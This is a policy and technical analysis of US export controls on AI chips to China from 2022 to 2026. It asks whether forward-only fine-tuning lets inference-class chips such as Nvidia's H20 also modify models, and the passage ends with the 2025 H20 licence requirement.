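# Do Export Controls That Separate Training Chips from Inference Chips Survive Forward-Only Fine-Tuning?

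## Training, fine-tuning and running a model, and why chips differ

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules have blocked the strongest chips but at times allowed weaker ones, such as Nvidia's H20, that run finished AI models well and train new ones slowly. A common argument for drawing the line there is that a country without training hardware can use advanced models but cannot make or alter them. Forward-only fine-tuning methods alter a model using only the computation that runs it. If these methods work well enough, chips sold for running models can also be used to change them. The question is how much of the argument would then hold.

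### What training changes

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged as matrices in a stack of layers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces output by multiplying its input by the matrices in each layer in turn. Llama 2 70B, which Meta published in 2023 for anyone to download, has 70 billion weights. They take up 140 gigabytes (GB) when each is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

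Pretraining produces a model's weights. Developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and correct the weights after each batch. Patel and Singh estimate the work with a rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, would take about 500 years to do this at 40% of its peak speed, so developers run thousands of chips together for weeks or months.

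Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The training procedure then shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. Either method can specialize a general model or remove its refusals, and developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. The amount of computation varies enormously. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on ten million tokens of examples requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly three hours of one H200's arithmetic. A large reinforcement-learning run can take far more, because the model must generate every rollout before it can be scored.

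Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. The weights stay as they are.

### One step of backpropagation

Almost all pretraining and fine-tuning relies on backpropagation, a procedure for working out how each weight should change. One step goes like this:

1. The chips run a batch of text through the model (a forward pass) and keep the intermediate results of every layer.
2. A formula turns the gap between the model's predictions and the right answers into a single number, the loss *L*.
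3. The chips work backwards from the last layer to the first, computing the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. The gradient for *W* is then (∂*L*/∂*y*)*x*ᵀ, so *x* must still be in memory from the forward pass. The layer below receives *W*ᵀ(∂*L*/∂*y*) and repeats the calculation.
4. An update rule, the optimiser, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

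Memory therefore has to hold the weights, the gradients, the optimiser's running averages (its "state") and the stored intermediate results. In a common set-up, everything except the intermediate results takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes for the weights alone. The intermediate results need further memory, which grows with the length and number of texts in the batch. Engineers can discard some of them and recompute them during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Even without this recomputation, the backward pass takes about four operations per weight per token, while the forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Together they make up the six in the rule of thumb.

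Training on many chips also requires them to exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At every step, the groups must average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. The gradient has one value per weight, so each copy of a 70-billion-weight model contributes about 140 GB at 16 bits. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic units spend much of their time idle.

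A forward pass alone needs much less. Once a layer has used the previous layer's results, the chip can discard them, and it stores no gradients or optimiser state. Copies of a model that serve different users have no gradients to average. A model too big for one chip still needs fast links between the chips that share it, in inference as much as in training. The technical case for treating chips differently rests mainly on what inference avoids. Somala makes this contrast in *Ban the H20*, a guest post on the newsletter ChinaTalk, noting that inference runs only forward passes and skips backpropagation and weight updates. Forward-only fine-tuning avoids most of the same demands, because it tries small random changes to the weights and keeps those that help.

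LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes fine-tuning less demanding by freezing the model's weights and training a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. A rank-16 pair has about 0.4% as many numbers as an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, and the gradients and optimiser state shrink in proportion. LoRA normally still uses backpropagation, so the chips must keep intermediate results and carry the error signal back through the frozen layers.

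Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4, which cuts a 70-billion-weight model from 140 GB to 70 or 35 GB. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, can reduce weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and can process a 175-billion-weight model in a few GPU-hours. Quantisation makes further training harder, because a coarsely rounded weight cannot change by a very small amount.

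### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. During both phases, the model stores intermediate results for past tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

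The roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review, shows where the limit falls. The speed a chip can reach is the smaller of two quantities:

speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes its own memory), and *I* is the number of operations the task performs per byte moved. The crossover is at *I* = *P*/*B*. For the H200, that is 989.5 trillion operations per second divided by 4.8 trillion bytes per second, or about 206 operations per byte.

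When a model writes an answer for one user, *I* is about 1, far below the crossover of 206, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token. An H200 with Llama 2 70B in memory would need about 29 milliseconds per token to read the weights and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It could write at most 34 tokens a second, and doubling its arithmetic speed would change almost nothing. This example slightly overstates what one chip can do, because the weights fill 140 of its 141 GB and leave no room for a useful cache. In practice an operator would quantise the model or use two chips. When the model reads a prompt of 2,000 tokens, each weight is read once and used for all 2,000, which puts *I* well above 206 and makes arithmetic speed the limit. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, reports a similar difference in measurements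 of Alibaba's Qwen3, where writing moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation than reading the prompt.

Whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a chip depends on the workload. An operator who serves 200 users at once reads each weight once for all of them, which raises *I* 200-fold. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, finds that large batches push the writing phase towards the arithmetic limit, while prompts as short as 64 tokens push the reading phase towards the bandwidth limit. Batching does not reduce reads of the key-value cache, because each user has a separate one that the chip re-reads for every token it writes. Patel and Singh put the size of this cache for Llama 2 70B at 1.3 GB with about 4,000 tokens of context and 42.9 GB with 128,000. Somala reports that chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when writing and 30–50% in training.

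A fine-tuning method that scores fixed texts with forward passes does the same kind of work as reading a prompt, and arithmetic speed usually limits it. A method that needs rollouts spends much of its time generating text, which depends more on memory bandwidth. A fine-tuning method that uses only inference will therefore not necessarily run quickly on a chip built for inference.

### Four properties of a chip, and two official measures

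Four numbers describe a chip well enough for most of what follows. The values are NVIDIA's published figures for the H200, with the arithmetic speed adjusted as explained below.

| Property | H200 | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second | Training; reading prompts |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | Whether the model fits, with its cache or its training data structures |
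| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes per second | Writing answers at small batch sizes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB per second to neighbouring GPUs, 128 GB per second over the standard PCIe connection | Averaging gradients; splitting a large model across chips |

US regulators look at the same four. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, now requires independent laboratories to check each of them before certain chips may leave for China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The central measure in the rules, however, concerns arithmetic alone. It is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as

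TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add computations, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so datasheets normally list 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The H200's datasheet speed must be halved before applying the rule, which counts operations on ordinary, dense matrices. AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity". The chip reaches that speed only on matrices in which half the entries are zero in a regular pattern, so that it can skip them. Halving the figure gives 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the same result because the chip does twice as many operations of half the length. Bernstein Research also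 gives 15,832, in a report cited by the South China Morning Post.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only those made with modern non-planar transistors. The H200 has one such die, the GH100, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists its area as 814 mm², so the H200's performance density is about 19.4. Dividing by area lets the controls cover small chips that do a lot of arithmetic for their size, which a buyer could otherwise collect in large numbers.

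Neither measure includes memory or interconnect. The H200 has the same logic die as the older H100, but NVIDIA lists nearly double the memory capacity and 1.4 times the bandwidth. In NVIDIA's own test, the H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast, partly because its extra memory allows a batch size of 32 instead of 8. TPP does not reflect this difference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), treats arithmetic speed as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck in inference. On that view, a limit on TPP mainly restricts training, whether or not its drafters intended that.

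### Two versions of the premise

The claim that restricting training hardware restricts what a country can do with AI runs together two ideas that can come apart.

**The strong version** is that a country without training chips cannot build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. This is close to what officials have written. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rules to chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the controls as aimed in large part at frontier models in China. Training was never the only concern, since the 2023 rule also mentions China's deployment of AI models, and *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated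 Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the restricted chips as being for both training and running models.

**The modification version** of the claim is that a country without training chips cannot substantially change models it already has, whether it built them or downloaded them. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not make this claim in its 2023 rule, and one passage suggests the opposite. The Bureau asked for technical ways to keep chips from training large models "while allowing AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale". Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other but at no more than 1 GB per second with anything outside the group. At that rate, sending a single 140 GB set of gradients out of the group would take over two minutes. This would severely slow a pretraining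 run across many groups but would not affect a fine-tuning job that fits inside one.

The two versions need separate tests because pretraining Llama 3 70B took over a million times as many operations as the ten-million-token fine-tuning job described earlier. A chip shortage that prevents such pretraining may therefore barely affect the fine-tuning. The results also depend on what counts as "substantially", since removing a model's refusals is a far smaller change than teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before.

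Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that the controls date from a time when inference played little part in frontier development, and that developers now depend on it to generate synthetic training data and run reinforcement learning. If a growing share of a frontier model's ability comes from changes made after pretraining, a failure of the modification version would weaken the strong version too, but would not refute it, because those changes still need a capable pretrained model to start from.

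## What the US chip rules measure, from 2022 to November 2026

An exporter who wants to know whether a chip needs a licence for China starts with the Commerce Control List. The list gives each kind of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and sets out the technical limits that bring a product under it. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in October 2022 and has amended several times. Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips come under 4A090.

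| Rule | What it covers | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first version of 3A090.a | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | 4,800 or more (trillions of operations per second × bit length) and 600 GB/s or more to other chips |
| October 2023, 3A090.a | The most powerful chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, 3A090.b | Less powerful data-centre chips | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
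| December 2024, 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 GB/s per mm² |
| January 2025, 4E091 (since rescinded) | Unpublished model weights | 10²⁶ training operations |
| January 2026, review policy | Chips eligible for case-by-case review for China | TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
| November 2026, § 744.24 | Computing power that data centres supply to Chinese companies | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |

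The limits for 3A090.a and 3A090.b date from October 2023 and appear to still be in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the entry in February 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change to these limits among the November 2026 amendments.

### October 2022: fast arithmetic and fast links

Under the first version of 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, not counting traffic with its working memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations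 per second as examples that reach exactly 4,800. In 2023 the Bureau replaced this measure with the similar one used today, TPP, after a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

The control-list entry mentions neither training nor inference. The interconnect condition would make sense as a limit on large training runs, in which chips must average their gradients at every step, but the Bureau did not give that as its reason. The published reasons concern uses, including faster military decisions, electronic warfare, weapons design and the surveillance of citizens. Several of these involve running a finished model, and some, such as simulating nuclear explosions, need no AI model.

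A chip's purpose did not affect its classification either. The entry covered graphics processors, tensor processors and chips built for a single application. One technical note described a basic computing unit as containing "zero or more modifiable weights". A chip with weights fixed in its circuits, which could run only one model and could not train any, would still have needed a licence if its arithmetic and links were fast enough.

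The rule applied only if a chip met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the chip's links while keeping its arithmetic speed. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

### October 2023: density in, interconnect out

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition, so a chip could no longer fall outside the entry just because its links were slower. In the rule, the Bureau came closest to explaining the change when it wrote that it had learned of additional chips that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule is also inconsistent about the transfer rate. The Bureau told a commenter who wanted a clearer definition that it was keeping that parameter in the revised entry, but the revised limits contain only TPP and performance density.

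The Bureau now openly stated that the new limits were aimed at training. Their heading describes them as revisions "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The Bureau said that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems with the less powerful chips in 3A090.b.

The Bureau added performance density to stop buyers from combining smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one. For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each together match one at the 4,800 limit. If each has a die of 250 mm², its performance density is 6.4, and it now needs a licence on its own. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 stays outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b at any density.

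The Bureau also treated chips under the two paragraphs differently. Applications to send 3A090.a data-centre chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that the Bureau would normally refuse them. For 3A090.b chips, the Bureau created a licence exception under which exporters could notify it and wait 25 days to learn whether they could ship without a licence.

One exemption depends on a chip's purpose. Chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" fall outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts many consumer graphics cards. Data-centre chips don't qualify, even if they are built only for inference.

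These limits leave little room for a large data-centre chip to avoid a licence. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip avoids one only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 mm² of modern logic, nearly twice the area of the H200's die. A designer who uses one die of about the H200's size must therefore keep TPP below 2,400. The designer can still add as much memory and interconnect bandwidth as the engineering allows, since neither counts toward the limits.

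### December 2024 and January 2025: memory stacks and model weights

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) first added memory to entry 3A090. Its new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data at the rates that inference needs. The paragraph sets a limit of 2 GB per second per mm² on memory bandwidth density, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area.

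Paragraph 3A090.c covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own AI processors. Whether a finished processor with HBM already in its package needs a licence depends on the limits for processors. For a few months, a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy the memory stacks but could buy an H20, which contains HBM, without one.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a tiered licensing system for chips worldwide. It also created ECCN 4E091, a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. This control applied regardless of which chips had been used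 for training.

The threshold for 4E091 was 10²⁶ training operations, about 16 times the compute used to pretrain Llama 3 70B. The ten-million-token fine-tuning job from the previous section takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, one 25-millionth of the threshold, so a job of that size would almost never determine whether a model exceeded it. The entry also did not cover published weights, so it would not have affected a company that downloaded an open model and altered it.

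The Diffusion Rule also measured the total computing power of a shipment. Under one of its licence exceptions, according to a summary on JD Supra, exporters had to notify the Bureau before any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000 or more, which is about 202 H200s. The November 2026 rule also adds up TPP, but for a different purpose.

The Bureau never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that the Commerce Department began rescinding it on 13 May 2025 and issued new guidance the same day. The guidance included a policy statement whose title refers to chips "used to train AI models", but the statement also covered running them, according to the risk-analysis firm Kharon. An exporter or cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that training or running a model for a Chinese company was connected to military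 intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This test depends on what the supplier knows about the customer, and Kharon's description of it includes no threshold for arithmetic speed.

A separate rule of January 2025 required chip factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless the designer is approved or authorised or the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 the Bureau narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese firm that orders a chip from a foreign factory faces the same presumption whether it designed the chip for training or solely for inference.

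### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the 3A090 limits but changed how it reviews licence applications. An H200 still needs a licence for China because its TPP of 15,832 is over three times the 4,800 limit. But the Bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second for DRAM, its main working memory. The Bureau gives two examples of chips that qualify, AMD's MI325X and the H200, which has a DRAM bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second.

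This was the first of the rules described here to set a numerical limit on a processor's memory bandwidth, which most often limits how fast a model can generate text. The limit covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, but excludes memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect, as long as the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth and have a laboratory check it, but the rule doesn't cap it.

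The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country, the presumption of denial remains.

The rule also caps volume, and the Bureau describes the cap in two ways. In the rule's introduction, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. In the regulation itself, the 50% applies to aggregate TPP, counted from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States up to the licence application. The two are equivalent for a single model of chip, because every unit has the same TPP, but could differ if a product came in several versions. Either way, the cap on China's supply depends on American sales rather than a fixed number of chips.

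Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and that the chips are not for military use. They must describe how the buyer will screen its remote users, and list for the Bureau any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Further conditions apply where the buyer or another user rents the chips out as a cloud service. The Bureau requires the receiving facility to manage and limit such services, "including AI model training and inference", to prevent unauthorised access. The exporter must then verify three things about the provider:

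- It complies with the rule's bans on certain uses and users, including military ones.
- It will not transfer model weights "trained on" the chips to any user that the licence application did not disclose, unless the Bureau authorises it.
- It will not give prohibited parties, such as military users, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The condition on weights still applies after the model leaves the chip. The rule does not define "trained" or mention backpropagation or any other method. In ordinary usage the word would cover weights changed with forward passes alone, so a cloud provider could not avoid the condition by arguing that its customers had only run inference computations. However, the condition applies only to cloud services that use licensed chips, not to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own H200s and then publishes the result.

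### November 2026: computing power at a distance

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's summary, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009. The Bureau concluded in that opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. Nothing was exported to the customer, because the chips stayed where they were.

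The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment. It follows an executive order in replacing the earlier rules' term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

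The new control, § 744.24, still applies to the movement of chips rather than to the rental itself. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The control also covers data centres that supply companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

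A data centre's owner or operator must also get a licence if the centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that exporters cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

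"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. That is a large installation for fine-tuning. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H200s, just under the threshold, could pretrain Llama 3 70B in about eight months, while the ten-million-token fine-tuning job takes one H200 about three hours.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. The Bureau therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole over a network. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the definition covers them. Some forward-only methods require sites to exchange only a few numbers at each step of a shared job, and it is unclear whether such sites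 would count as linked.

It is also unclear whose computing power goes into the sum. Wiley describes the threshold in terms of supply to a single company, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and lists the method of aggregation as a subject for public comment. A data centre could serve several Chinese companies with 757 H200s each if each customer has its own allowance, but not if they share one.

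The stated aim covers both training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security first writes of undermining Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", and later refers to computing power sufficient for the "training or running" of such models. The Bureau exempted only one type of work, commercial recommender systems, and not inference in general. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show people, and the Bureau exempted them because it does not see the same security threat in them.

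The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

Finally, the Bureau formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the separate classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survive: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology.

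### Where the H20 falls

The H20 has the same 814 mm² die as the H200 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. The H20 peaks at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a performance density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

| Limit in 3A090 | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|
| .a: TPP of 4,800 or more | No, TPP is less than half of this |
| .a: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | No, density is about half of this |
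| .b: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | No, TPP is 32 too low |
| .b: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | No, density is about 0.3 too low |

The H20 is therefore outside 3A090, by just over 1% on one of the limits. It most likely belongs in ECCN 3A991.p, a catch-all that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in 2022 for chips that can perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. That entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which at the time required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea but not to China.

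The licence requirement for selling H20s to China comes from a letter that the US government sent Nvidia in April 2025. The Bureau can use such letters to impose a requirement on a named company without changing the published list. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that matches its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b don't include either kind of bandwidth.

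The public rules do not settle how the Bureau of Industry and Security should judge an application to export an H20. The Bureau wrote that its January 2026 review policy covers the H200 and "less advanced chips", which include the H20. But the policy formally applies to items that already need a licence under the published regional-stability controls, and the H20 does not need one under those controls.

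The November 2026 rule probably does not cover H20s abroad either. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as those in 3A090 other than memory, those in 4A090, and related entries for products that meet the same limits. Going by that list, a Malaysian data centre could rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company without a licence under § 744.24. The letter to Nvidia, as the company described it, covers sales to Chinese companies wherever they operate. It does not obviously cover a sale to a Malaysian company that rents the chips out, and it does not bind an operator who already owns them.

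It is less clear how the rules treat a data centre that mixes H20s with H200s, because the legal summaries do not settle whether chips below the 3A090 limits count towards the total. Even if they did, aggregate TPP would give little weight to chips whose strength is memory. It would take 5,068 H20s to cross the threshold, and at about 4 terabytes per second each, they would have more than five times the combined memory bandwidth of 758 H200s.

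### No legal definition of a training chip

None of these rules defines a training chip or an inference chip. The distinction comes from what the rules measure. Since October 2023, the limits that determine whether a processor needs a licence have applied to arithmetic performance but not to memory or links between chips, so a manufacturer could build a chip with weak arithmetic performance but strong memory and links. The H20 is the clearest case, and people came to call it an inference chip because the limits had left its memory and links intact.

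The Bureau's stated reasons only partly fit this. It wrote most strongly about training in 2023, but even then it did not say that chips for running models were harmless. Two later measures, the January 2026 ceiling and the letter to Nvidia, restrict memory bandwidth, the property that makes a chip good at inference.

The texts support the modification version of the premise even less. No limit in 3A090 refers to fine-tuning. The only control on weights as such, 4E091, did not cover published models, and the January 2026 rule's condition on weights applies only to cloud services on licensed chips.

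Rule texts reliably show what needs a licence and what officials said they wanted, but they are poor evidence of what happened afterwards. The October 2022 limits looked like a barrier to training, but within a year the Bureau found that chips just outside them could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and the Bureau never enforced it. To know which chips Chinese companies could buy, one has to look at the licensing decisions.

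## The H20 and later decisions on chips for China

Within weeks of the October 2023 limits, Nvidia had a chip ready that complied with them. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 9 November, described three new products for China, the H20, L20 and L2. It reported that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. Nvidia later told investors that it had designed the H20 primarily for the Chinese market.

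### A chip built to the limits

Nvidia set the H20's arithmetic speed just below the 2023 limits. Those limits did not cover memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia did not need to weaken either.

| | H100 | H800 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 990 | 989 | 990 | 148 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
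| Interconnect bandwidth to neighbouring chips (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Operations per byte above which arithmetic is the limit | 295 | 295 | 206 | 37 |

The H100 and H200 figures for arithmetic and memory come from Patel and Singh, and the H200's link speed comes from Lenovo Press. The last row is the first row divided by the third. The best source for the H800 and H20 is *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company that runs very large H20 clusters.

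The link speed matters because slow links had been the H800's main weakness. Nvidia does not seem to offer a public datasheet for the H20, and a buyer who asked for one on the company's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*) was advised to contact the sales team. But groups that run the chip agree on its link speed. Ant Group's engineers list 900 GB per second for the H20 and 400 for the H800. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, also gives 900 for the H20. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, confirms that Nvidia cut the H800's links from 900 to 400 GB per second "for regulatory compliance". The engineers avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training because the slower links made it inefficient.

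The H20 kept the full link speed that the H800 had lost, because slow links no longer helped a chip avoid a licence. Between servers, however, Ant Group's H20 machines have half the network bandwidth of its H800 machines, with four 400-gigabit cards each instead of eight. This is probably due to how the servers were configured rather than a limit of the chip.

The last row of the table shows the kind of chip that resulted. When a task needs fewer than 37 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both the H20 and the H100, and the H20 is faster by the ratio of their bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35, or 19%. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 operations per byte. Reading a long prompt takes far more operations per byte, and the H100 does it up to 6.7 times as fast. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage in running language models at over 20%, close to what bandwidth alone predicts. That advantage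 applies only to writing answers, and only up to a certain batch size. A fine-tuning method that scores fixed texts with forward passes would run more slowly on the H20 than on the H100.

The number of users an H20 can serve before its arithmetic becomes the limit depends on the model. DeepSeek's models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the weights, so they do less arithmetic for each byte they read. Liu (2026) calculates in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that such a model needs about 11 operations per byte when writing answers to 64 requests at once on 16 H20s. At 8-bit precision, the H20's arithmetic becomes the limit above 74 operations per byte. A system using 80% of the chips' memory bandwidth would therefore use only 12% of their arithmetic capacity. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-R1, arithmetic became the limit at larger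 batches, such as 32 requests per chip.

According to IFP, Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion by April 2025, or about $12,300 each. Patel and Singh put the price of an H200 at $30,000 to $35,000. At those prices, a buyer of H20s paid about half as much as a buyer of H200s for each unit of memory bandwidth, but roughly two and a half times as much for each unit of arithmetic. The limits had therefore made training more expensive for Chinese companies, but not impossible.

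### April to December 2025: licence, reversal and refusal

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025. It sold $4.6 billion worth between late January and early April, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, according to NVIDIA (2025).

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. The requirement also covers chips that match the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and it applies to sales to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

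Nvidia's filing gives only one reason, the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". An existing rule barred exporters from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, and it defined a supercomputer by its total arithmetic speed within a given space. The stated reason therefore concerned the size of an installation, while the named properties were the ones that make a chip good at generating answers. Nvidia mentions neither training nor inference in its account of the government's message, which may have contained more than Nvidia reported.

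Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. For Nvidia, it worked at first as a ban. The company could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

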